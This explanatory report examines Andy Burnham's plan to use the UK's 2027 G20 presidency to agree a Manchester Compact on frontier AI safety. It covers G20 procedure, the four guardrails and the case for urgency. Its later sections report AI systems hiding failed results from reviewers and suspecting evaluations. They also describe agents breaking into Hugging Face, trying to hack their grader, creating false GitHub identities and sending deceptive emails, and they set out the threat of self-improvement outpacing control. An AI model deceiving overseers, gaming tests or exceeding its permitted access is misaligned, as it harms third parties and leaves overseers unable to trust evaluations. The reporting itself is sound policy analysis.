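# Andy Burnham's pledge to centre the UK's 2027 G20 presidency on AI safety standards

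## What is the G20, and what can the country that chairs it do?

The Group of Twenty, or G20, is a forum where the governments of the world's largest economies meet to agree on common policies. It has 21 members: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and the African Union. Together they account for 85% of global GDP, 75% of international trade and two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The forum began as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and heads of government have attended since the 2008 financial crisis.

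The United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since 20 July 2026, wants to use the year to reach an international agreement on artificial intelligence. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. How far a chair can advance such a plan depends on the G20's procedures, which are few.

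When the G20 (2025) reviewed its working methods, members described the forum as informal, meaning that it has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. They also reaffirmed that they decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a majority cannot overrule a minority. The G20 cannot make binding law. Its main product is the leaders' declaration, which heads of government agree at the annual summit. The declaration is a political commitment that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces.

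### What the presidency controls

The chair, or presidency, changes every year. Member countries are divided into groups that take turns, and each country in a group is equally entitled to the job when the group's turn comes (G20, South African presidency website). The first full cycle since 2008 ended in 2025 (G20, 2025). At the Johannesburg summit that November, members agreed on the United Kingdom for 2027 and South Korea for 2028, according to the G20 Research Group (2025) at the University of Toronto.

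The previous, current and next chairs form a "troika", which is supposed to give the work some continuity. In 2027 the troika should therefore consist of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

The G20 has no secretariat, so the presidency's own officials call the meetings and write the papers, which gives the chair much of its influence. The presidency is formally required to consult the other members on the agenda, but the American presidency of 2026 showed that it still has wide latitude. *The G20*, a guide from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), counts seven working groups on financial matters and another 15 on other subjects, from agriculture to the digital economy. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2025) announced that the G20 would use four working groups, on themes chosen by the US: deregulation, energy supply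 and new technology. A British presidency could use the same power to give AI its own working group.

The host also decides who attends, and its control of the venue lets it keep out even a full member. Each host invites about six guest leaders, often from its own region, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Rubio used the same announcement to invite Poland and to refuse South Africa, which is a full member and, as the previous chair, belonged to the troika. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* found the implications of the exclusion unclear, since South Africa formally remains a member, but noted that the country was absent from the first negotiators' meeting of America's year as chair. No rule seems to have prevented the exclusion.

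Britain may face a version of this question over Russia. *Russia Will Actively Engage in G20 Work, Including in 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 5 December 2026, reported that Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's G20 envoy, expected his country to take an active part in 2027. In November he had complained that the British government had taken no clear position on whether Russia could attend events in Britain.

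Time limits what the chair can do. Rogers (2026) points out in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* that governments shape their presidencies at least a year ahead. Burnham inherited plans from his predecessor, Keir Starmer, and can still change them. But officials in other capitals need time to work out a position on anything new, and a late proposal gives them an easy reason to put it off.

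### From working group to leaders' declaration

If the British presidency wanted the G20 to agree that AI developers should report serious incidents to a public authority, British officials would first write an "issues note", which sets out the work left unfinished in earlier years and whatever the new chair wants to add. The note would then go to a working group, where civil servants from each member's relevant ministries meet officials from invited countries and international organisations. According to SAIIA, there are over 100 such technical meetings a year.

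Working groups belong to either the finance track, which finance ministries run, or the sherpa track, named after the leaders' personal representatives, who are called sherpas. Digital policy belongs to the sherpa track, so the incident-reporting proposal would probably go there.

Objections start in the working group, mostly out of public view. An official whose government dislikes the proposal can ask for a softer verb, an exception for national security, or deletion. The chair drafts the text and can refuse, but it gains little by refusing for long, because the same government must approve the text again at every later stage.

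Ministers come next, and two meetings in North Carolina in the same week of 2026 show how differently this stage can go. In Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September, ministers responsible for innovation agreed a joint statement on AI and other emerging technologies. "We had all 20 countries agree," said Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, as IANS (2026) reported. (The G20 has 21 members; 20 is what remains without South Africa.)

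In Asheville, finance ministers and central bankers had just failed to agree on a joint statement. China objected to four of the 17 paragraphs in the American text. One covered wars and the Strait of Hormuz, two covered trade imbalances, and one covered government debt restructuring (Axios, 2026). A joint statement requires unanimous support, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies*, so China's objection was enough to prevent one. The United States then published the text as a chair's statement, which the host issues on its own authority. A footnote in the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) lists the disputed paragraphs and confirms that all the members present except China agreed to the text.

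A chair's statement is an acceptable outcome. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, describes a long tradition of finance meetings ending this way, and several since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have done so or produced no communiqué. The statement preserves the text and shows which governments objected. But it cannot commit an objecting government to the passages it rejected, and for an agreement on AI, that might be the government whose commitment mattered most.

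Kirton also suggests that China may have held out because its delegates were leaving any concession for President Xi Jinping to make in person, or because the Americans insisted too hard on their own wording. If the first explanation is right, a country can block agreement at the ministerial stage as a bargaining position and still concede later.

The sherpas oversee the negotiations throughout the year and prepare the declaration. They draw on what ministers have agreed but do not have to copy it, and a member that gave way in September can reopen the point in November. By the time the leaders arrive, their sherpas have usually agreed most of the text and left them the few disputes that only a head of government can resolve. If one member still holds out, the others must drop the passage, weaken it until nobody objects, or do without a joint declaration.

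The veto has a limit, as the 2025 Johannesburg summit showed. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* recounts that the United States boycotted the summit, yet the other leaders adopted a declaration that covered responsible AI governance, among much else. Rubio complained afterwards that South Africa had "routinely ignored" American objections to consensus texts. In practice, consensus seems to mean agreement among the members present, at least when the chair is willing to proceed on that basis. Britain might not want to do so. South Africa lost its invitation for the following year, and a declaration on AI without the United States would leave out the country where many of the leading developers are based.

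The presidency also does not control what happens after the summit. The Chapel Hill statement is typical of how members write when they want to stay free to act. In it, the G20 (2026) ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", and said that they "aim to" build national frameworks informed by the agreed principles. It would be hard to show that a government that did nothing had breached the statement. The chair cannot send inspectors or impose penalties, and it hands the agenda to another member within about a year.

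### Principles, standards and frontier AI

Burnham has spoken of agreeing both principles and standards. A principle states an aim, such as that developers should be open about serious failures, while a standard states what must be done in terms that someone else can check. A rule that a developer must notify a named authority within, say, three days of learning that a model has escaped its test environment would be a standard, because an outsider could compare the dates of discovery and notification to see whether the developer had complied.

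*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which G20 ministers adopted at Chapel Hill, belongs to the first kind. It asks governments to promote innovation by encouraging private investment and collaboration, and it would be hard to show that a government had breached that. The finance ministers' text from Asheville contains an example of the second kind. In it, they encouraged the use of ISO 20022, a common data format for payments, and anyone can check whether a payment message fits that format.

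Consensus is harder to reach on standards than on principles. A government can endorse a principle without changing what it does, but a standard may require it to pass a law, open its companies to inspection or admit that it has fallen short. It therefore has more reason to object to a standard, and negotiators usually settle objections by making the wording vaguer. As a result, G20 drafts tend to move from standards back towards principles. A chair can resist this for particular passages, but probably not for a whole text.

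The proposed agreement mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks, unlike a system built only to read X-rays. Developers keep releasing better models, so a standard that named today's models would soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and researches their risks. The G20 has no comparable body. If its members agreed that such models should be checked before release, national bodies like AISI or independent evaluators would have to do the checking, and many members would need to build up the expertise first.

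### The calendar

The American G20 presidency began on 1 December 2025, according to the US State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025), and both tracks held their first meetings in Washington two weeks later. Ministers met through the spring and autumn of 2026. The sherpas held their third meeting on 1 and 2 October, and foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of the month. The leaders' summit takes place in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

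The Cabinet Office's announcement of the Manchester summit gives no starting date for the British presidency, and two other sources differ. RIA Novosti's *Бердыев оценил сроки первой встречи шерп G20 при председательстве Британии* (2026) reported on 5 December that, according to Berdyev, the United States would hand over at the Miami summit, where London would also announce its plans. Focus 2030's *G7 and G20 Agendas*, a calendar from a French development organisation, dates the British presidency from 1 January to 31 December 2027. Both could be right, since the handover ceremony and the term of office need not coincide. South Africa handed over to the United States at a low-key event some days after its own summit, and the American term began on 1 December. The United States still held the presidency on 6 December 2026.

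Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester before he succeeded Starmer. Days before he took office, PoliticsHome's *How Will Andy Burnham's First Months On The World Stage Play Out?* (2026) described him as having put domestic issues at the heart of his agenda. Komersant Ukrainian's *Media outlets have reported on the venue for the 2027 G20 summit* cites a Times report that, by the evening of 20 July, he had told President Trump the 2027 summit would be in Manchester.

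The Cabinet Office confirmed the choice on 23 September. Leaders will meet at the Manchester Central Convention Centre on 27 and 28 November 2027, and other G20 events will take place around the United Kingdom during the year. Britain last hosted the G20 in 2009, when leaders pledged an additional $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis.

Berdyev expects the first sherpa meeting under the British presidency in January. That would give British officials ten or eleven months from then to prepare a text for the summit, compared with the twelve the Americans had.

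## What did Burnham promise, and what has the promise become?

Burnham announced his plan for AI on 22 September 2026, in his first speech to the UN General Assembly. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee which principles he had in mind, and his office named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. By then he was speaking with much more urgency, but no standards had yet appeared, and they are the harder part of the pledge.

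### The offer to act as an honest broker

Burnham floated the idea to reporters on the eve of the Assembly. Drawing on Politico's account of the briefing, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he called Britain "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI". He pointed to its relationships with the European Union, the United States and China, and said British expertise, including AISI's, could let it act as an "honest broker".

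Burnham named more of Britain's relationships in the speech. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, a Press Association report, quotes him calling Britain "America's closest ally" and citing its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. He also mentioned Britain's seat on the UN Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries.

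An honest broker normally has no stake in the outcome, but Britain does. Newsroom America's *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech. Google DeepMind, one of the developers that common standards would cover, has its head office in London. Burnham's claim makes more sense if it means that British officials can get a hearing in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, whether or not they achieve anything there.

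Burnham told the reporters that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again, but that he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He planned to assure President Trump, whom he was about to meet for the first time as prime minister, that Britain would take a measured approach.

### What the UN speech promised

In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) began with Brexit, defence and Russian disinformation, and first mentioned AI as something that would "multiply the threat" from hostile states. He later promised to put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 Presidency next year", as Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, and said Britain would work towards a single set of principles and standards. These were meant to "ensure the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness" and to make AI development safe.

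That sentence holds most of the pledge, and some of its terms ask for much more than others.

"Single" and "global" suggest one text for every country. The G20 cannot deliver that by itself, because most of the world's governments have no seat of their own. But American and Chinese companies lead AI development, according to the Press Association report, and both countries are G20 members. An agreement that G20 governments applied at home could therefore reach most frontier developers without covering every country.

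Burnham asked for both "transparency" and "access". Transparency concerns what a developer discloses, while access allows a government or an independent evaluator to examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's records directly. Without access, nobody outside a company can tell whether its safety report is right. Burnham had a practical reason to ask for both. AISI still relied heavily on the voluntary cooperation of developers, Koopman writes, and Anthropic had declined to let it examine the company's latest model before release.

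"Preparedness" is a fairly modest aim. Suppose a government learns two months before a model's release that the model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. It can use that time to have the flaws repaired, even if it has no power to stop the release. Making AI development safe is far more ambitious, and the sentence includes no test for whether it has been achieved.

Burnham also said that "elected governments who serve working people" must take the fundamental decisions on AI, which are "too important to be left to chance". Koopman reads this as a contrast with technology companies, which is surely what Burnham meant. Taken literally, though, his words would seem to exclude China and Saudi Arabia, G20 members whose governments do not face competitive national elections and whose consent an agreement would need.

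Burnham took his model from the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and put them into effect at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now", he said. The speech gave no more detailed mechanism than this. The G20 cannot make binding law, so under this model national parliaments and regulators would make the rules binding. The weakness is that each government would decide how much of the agreement to turn into law.

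Finally, Burnham said that the plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others" and named the one Norway had proposed that week. This Norwegian-Finnish initiative called for international control of AI and had the support of more than 20 countries, but Britain had not joined it. Burnham did not explain how he would combine it with the G20 plan. Germany and Canada support the initiative and belong to the G20, but Norway and Finland have no national seats there. A G20 text could borrow the initiative's ideas, but supporters without a seat could join the discussions only if Britain invited them as guests, and even then they could not block a text they thought too weak.

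### From New York to the Liaison Committee

The pledge gained little public detail over the next few weeks. On 8 October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Without that agreement, ministers would have had difficulty proposing any international standards, though they could still promise them.

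On 12 October, in *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026), Burnham discussed Ukraine, Russian sabotage, the Middle East, the Falkland Islands and the coming UK-EU summit before he mentioned AI. The order is weak evidence of his priorities, since he had to cover three weeks of diplomacy and a recent attack on an air base in England.

The change came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other Commons committees and jointly question the prime minister. In an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham answered by reading from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then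 put forward four principles "to start this conversation".

He presented them modestly, telling the committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and no unique approach that everyone had to adopt, and that its job was to convene. He said "principles" for most of the exchange, then switched to "guardrails", which he credited to Trump, so that everyone would be "talking the same language". The choice was probably deliberate, given that Trump had told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any global scheme of control.

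*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the written announcement published the same afternoon, was bolder. It called the four principles "four key guardrails" that needed urgent international agreement. Burnham now aimed to agree "a 'Manchester Compact' on AI safety" during the British presidency. The name presumably comes from the host city.

Burnham's tone had changed considerably since September, when he had not wanted to be a doom-monger. He now warned of "a dangerous tipping point", although he still told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that he admitted he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own minister in the Cabinet.

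### The four guardrails

The announcement gives each guardrail a single clause. Burnham's spoken version to the committee differs in places, and some of the differences matter.

**Human control.** AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham told the committee there had to be control "at every level". The clause does not define "we". A developer, a customer and a government may want different things from the same model, and a model that helped a criminal user would be doing what that user wanted.

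**Openness about risks and incidents.** Developers should share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and be "quick to report incidents". Of the four, this is the closest to something an outsider could check, because an incident report has a date. The government has not yet set a reporting deadline for the Compact, though the same announcement describes a British cyber-security bill that would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

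**Independent checks.** The official wording is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". In the hearing, Burnham described the experts as "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but the written version leaves this out. The omission matters because an embedded expert could watch a company's work as it happened, whereas an outside tester may see only a finished model for a short time. The idea may still be under consideration, or officials may not have wanted to commit to it in writing before consulting the companies and other governments.

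**Public benefit.** The pledge says the public should be able to feel confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", "built for science and medicine and kept ...". Burnham was blunter in person, saying that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Any government could endorse the aim of beneficial AI, but restricting who can have it could be contentious. G20 members would have trouble agreeing on who the good actors are, and a strict reading could count against releasing powerful models for anyone to download.

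All four are principles rather than standards, because a government could sign them without knowing what it had to do next. That makes them suitable for opening a negotiation, which is how Burnham described them.

Byrne asked whether the AI companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that they had come partly out of his conversations with the companies, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed because they too were worried about the pace. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. This was only a partial answer, because an executive can sincerely want governments to intervene and still object to on-site inspectors.

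### The promised standards

Under the announcement, AISI is responsible for turning the aims into standards. The institute "will publish details on new international standards for discussion" before the Miami summit, and the government has asked AI companies to work with the institute on them. The phrase "for discussion" suggests a draft for other governments to respond to rather than a finished British position.

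As of 6 December it was unclear whether AISI had published anything. On 4 December Enikos, following Politico, said Britain's first task in the G20 was to reach consensus on technical standards for advanced AI, based on the four guardrails. If the institute published just before Miami, other governments would have only days to read the proposals, too little time for serious negotiation at the summit. That would not necessarily be a failure, because Britain's presidency would only be starting. Officials who received a draft in December could arrive at the first British sherpa meeting in January with instructions from their ministers.

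Having AISI write the paper has advantages. Its staff test frontier models, so they know which requirements an evaluator could verify, and rival governments may find a technical paper easier to discuss than a political one. But AISI is part of the British state, so any government that distrusts British motives, or thinks Britain is too close to the United States, can treat the proposals as one country's opening negotiating position.

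Burnham also offered practical help. He said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, to help them ensure that frontier models are safe. He also offered companies the institute's support for independent evaluation of their models. The offer to governments matters more for a G20 agreement, because most members could not test a frontier model themselves. A finance or digital ministry without testing specialists is more likely to accept a rule on independent checks if someone will help it carry them out.

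The announcement does not set terms for this help. Other governments would need to know whether AISI would test models on their behalf, train their staff or share its findings, and who would pay. AISI may also be limited in what it can share, because companies that let it examine their models voluntarily could attach conditions. They might give it less access if they expected the results to reach the 20 other G20 members.

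The timetable is harder to reconcile with Burnham's language. He told the committee that, according to all the advice he had received, the decisive choices would come during Britain's presidency. A Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), paraphrases him as also acknowledging that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

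That remark implies that something has to happen earlier. AISI's paper is one early step. The handover in Miami is another, and Burnham told the committee that Britain could "start to convene people" after it. Neither step would bind a developer or change what a government does. For now, the only commitment with a date before the end of 2026 is to publish a document. The G20's procedures would allow Britain to seek an interim agreement among ministers in the spring or summer, but neither the announcement nor the reports of the hearing include such a proposal.

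### How the pledge changed

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | A single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI | A Manchester Compact on AI safety |
| **Content** | Transparency, access, preparedness and safe development | Human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit |
| **Timing** | During the 2027 presidency | Details of standards before the Miami summit; the Compact during 2027, with an admission that November 2027 is too long to wait |
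| **Who acts** | Elected governments, which agree principles together and apply them at home | Governments, with developers reporting, independent experts checking, and AISI drafting standards and advising other countries |

The plan has become more concrete in most respects. It now has a name, a list of contents, a body responsible for the first draft, and rough roles for developers and outside experts.

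In other respects Burnham has asked for less. The word "access" was prominent in September but does not appear in the guardrails. Governments would be "told about the risks", and independent experts would check that developers are managing them. Experts can hardly do this without some access, so access is still implied. But for governments themselves, the November text includes only a right to receive information, which is a weaker demand than a right to examine models. Negotiators could use AISI's standards to restore the stronger demand, or they could find it convenient to leave it out.

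"Preparedness" has gone too, replaced by human control as the central idea. This is a much harder goal. Governments can prepare for a powerful model by learning about it in time and strengthening their defences, but keeping humans in control of every such model depends on how developers build and supervise their systems, and on technical problems that nobody has fully solved. The new emphasis follows from the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement.

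Burnham still draws the comparison with 2008. Enikos reports that he hopes to follow the model of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought wealthy countries together to strengthen financial regulation. In the announcement, Burnham also repeated his insistence on elected governments, but he did not mention Norway's proposal, which he had singled out for praise in New York.

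### What remains undecided

The Compact's value will largely depend on four things that are missing from both the UN speech, as reported, and the announcement of 30 November.

The most basic open question is the Compact's legal form. It could be a few paragraphs in the leaders' declaration, a separate document that the declaration endorses, or a pledge that only some governments sign. The word "compact" fits any of these. The first two would need consensus, so both the United States and China would have to agree. A pledge among willing governments would not need consensus, and Enikos' summary of the Politico analysis uses the phrase "coalition of the willing" in its heading. Such a coalition could adopt stronger commitments, but it would leave out any government that found them too strong. Burnham has spoken of a G20 agreement, which suggests that he still aims for consensus.

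The guardrails' coverage is also undecided. In September Burnham spoke of frontier AI, while the guardrails refer simply to AI. Negotiators would need a test for which models are covered, based perhaps on the computing power used in training or on what a model can do. They would also have to decide whether the rules apply before a model is released. An agreement that covered only products on sale would miss the danger Burnham described to the committee, which arises inside the companies, where developers use AI to build the next model.

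The "independent experts" might come from AISI and similar public bodies, from private evaluators whom the companies hire, or from some new international panel. Each choice raises a different problem of trust, and independence also depends on what the experts are allowed to publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. The guardrail as written would let a company admit an expert and still control which of the expert's findings anyone else could see.

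Lastly, Burnham has proposed no consequences for a developer that hides an incident or a government that ignores what it signed. On the 2008 model, penalties for companies would come from national law. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation. Other members could reasonably ask what Britain would do to a developer that broke the Compact.

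## Why did the British government decide the matter was urgent?

The government argues that AI companies have begun to automate their own research, and that the resulting speed could leave people unable to check or correct what the companies build. Burnham came to this position gradually. In September he referred only to warnings he had heard. By 30 November he had received a letter from AISI and recently spoken with the heads of two leading developers, and one of his own departments had suffered a cyberattack.

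### The warnings before the UN speech

Burnham told the General Assembly that everyone had heard the warnings about AI and that they had to be taken seriously. According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report, he was referring to safety worries that had grown in the previous few weeks. Many people had given such warnings, but he named none of them in that remark.

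In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, followed in July. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

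The employees who signed asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Burnham's later plan resembles their request.

The warnings became more frequent in September. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had published two pieces on AI's role in its own research at about the same time, an account of how its researchers use coding agents and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down.

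Four days later, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI in an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the society's president (*Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI*, 2026). They added that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies.

That last point matters because the people in the industry who are giving warnings have a stake in the outcome. A slowdown would cost them sales, which makes their warnings more credible, but rules that only large companies can afford to follow would also protect them from smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The mathematicians have no such stake, but they cannot see what happens inside the companies. AISI is better placed to judge the risks than either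 group because it tests frontier models and does not sell them.

Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that on 28 September the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". The warning came too late to have prompted the speech, but it may have contributed to Burnham's sharper tone in November.

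### Recursive self-improvement

These people worry most about recursive self-improvement, which differs from ordinary automation because it involves a feedback loop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes it as an AI system improving its own design, training or code, then using the improved version to make further improvements.

In the technology newsletter *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) divides the path to recursive self-improvement into three stages. At first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results, with some help from AI. Later, AI does most of this work under human supervision. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with nobody involved. Only the final stage is full recursive self-improvement, and Parekh places the industry in the second.

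Safety testing could fall behind if each AI model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its first model, and each new model makes its research one and a half times as fast. The second model would then take eight months and the third a little over five. A safety team that needs six months to test a model properly would finish with the first before the second was ready, but would still be testing the second when the third was ready.

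The example assumes that research never gets harder. If each model also took 50% more work than the one before, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed, and a new model would arrive every 12 months indefinitely. A shortage of computer chips for experiments could have a similar effect. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on whether AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down, and nobody can settle that by argument alone.

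### What AISI told the Prime Minister

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, signed the letter of 29 November. Burnham asked them to publish it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee. In the letter, they described what companies already do and then what might follow, with decreasing certainty.

The directors wrote that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two company figures that the directors cited.

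OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. This measures how much AI the researchers used, not how much research they produced. The ratio would be lower if pay included shares, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies.

Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is more informative because it describes the work itself. It depends on what counts as leading a task, and the 26% may be mostly easier tasks. But if Anthropic used the same definition throughout, the rise is a real change in how the company works.

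*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) also reports AISI's own measurements, which showed that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If AI could complete a one-hour task, a year later it could complete one of nearly three hours at the earlier rate, or more than five hours at the later rate. These figures are good evidence that capabilities are growing faster, but they do not identify the cause, which could be more computing power or better human ideas.

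More direct evidence comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses AI models and safety practices. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This supports AISI's claim of acceleration but does not show that the acceleration will continue, because a company could double its speed once and then stay there.

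De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would keep substantially more capable systems safe.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate the problem. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The reasoning may have contained excuses that the model accepted. This is a problem for companies that want to use AI to supervise AI because people cannot read everything it produces.

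In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. This weakens both AISI's own methods and the independent checks that Burnham wants in the Manchester Compact.

AISI's directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham passed on part of this caution, telling MPs that the institute was not certain. But ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he also told them "we're at the tipping point", which made the possibility AISI had described sound like a present fact.

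The argument for urgency rests on the last step. The directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might emerge only once it was already under way. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late, and the G20 is slow even when its members agree. But this reasoning is weak in one respect, because it makes the absence of evidence seem unimportant. It is a good reason to prepare and to demand information from companies, but a weaker reason for any particular restriction. The argument would be stronger if AISI named the results that would make it less worried.

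### Evidence for slower progress

No company is known to have reached Parekh's final stage. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to in the near future. His admission that they could not yet do so is somewhat more credible because he was arguing for restrictions.

A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) in the summer that the main obstacle to AI improving itself was checking its work. Developers can write far more code with AI, Yang said, but they must check it carefully because some of it does not work. An AI that cannot tell whether its own work is good may get stuck after one round of improvement. Yang was unsure whether models would ever improve themselves unaided, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told the magazine that he expected them to overcome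 such barriers.

Some of Anthropic's results fit Yang's explanation. Boston Global Forum's *When Intelligence Builds Itself* describes an internal test in which each new model tries to make its own training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in mid-2025 to about 52-fold in early 2026. A model can check this kind of work by running the code and timing it. Much research cannot be tested that quickly, so success here does not show that a model could run a whole research programme.

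Yang's doubt concerns the final stage, in which AI does the research alone. It is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement, and models have improved since the summer. It does much less to weaken AISI's claim that AI already speeds up research, because a company will move faster when AI writes the code, even if people still supply the ideas and check the results. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems, according to Boston Global Forum. Yang's doubt also does not address whether safety techniques work. If they are as weak as AISI believes, even a modest acceleration in AI research is a problem.

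Anthropic's researchers were less doubtful than Yang. In the same mid-2026 account, they said that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, but that some systems could reach it within about two years. A leaders' summit in November 2027 would fall near the end of that period.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Recursive self-improvement is still partly a forecast, but models have already acted outside their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating their performance.

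He gave the incident as his second reason for wanting to slow down, and wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The attempt on the grader suggests that the agents were more likely trying to cheat on a test than to rebel. That is little comfort, since Hugging Face was attacked either way. Amodei's forecast is much less certain than the facts of the break-in, because it assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that developers will not improve their safeguards in time.

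The problem also occurred at AISI on 28 July, when a model took unauthorised actions during the institute's own cyber testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes what was apparently the same incident, in which models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI worked with GitHub to clear up afterwards.

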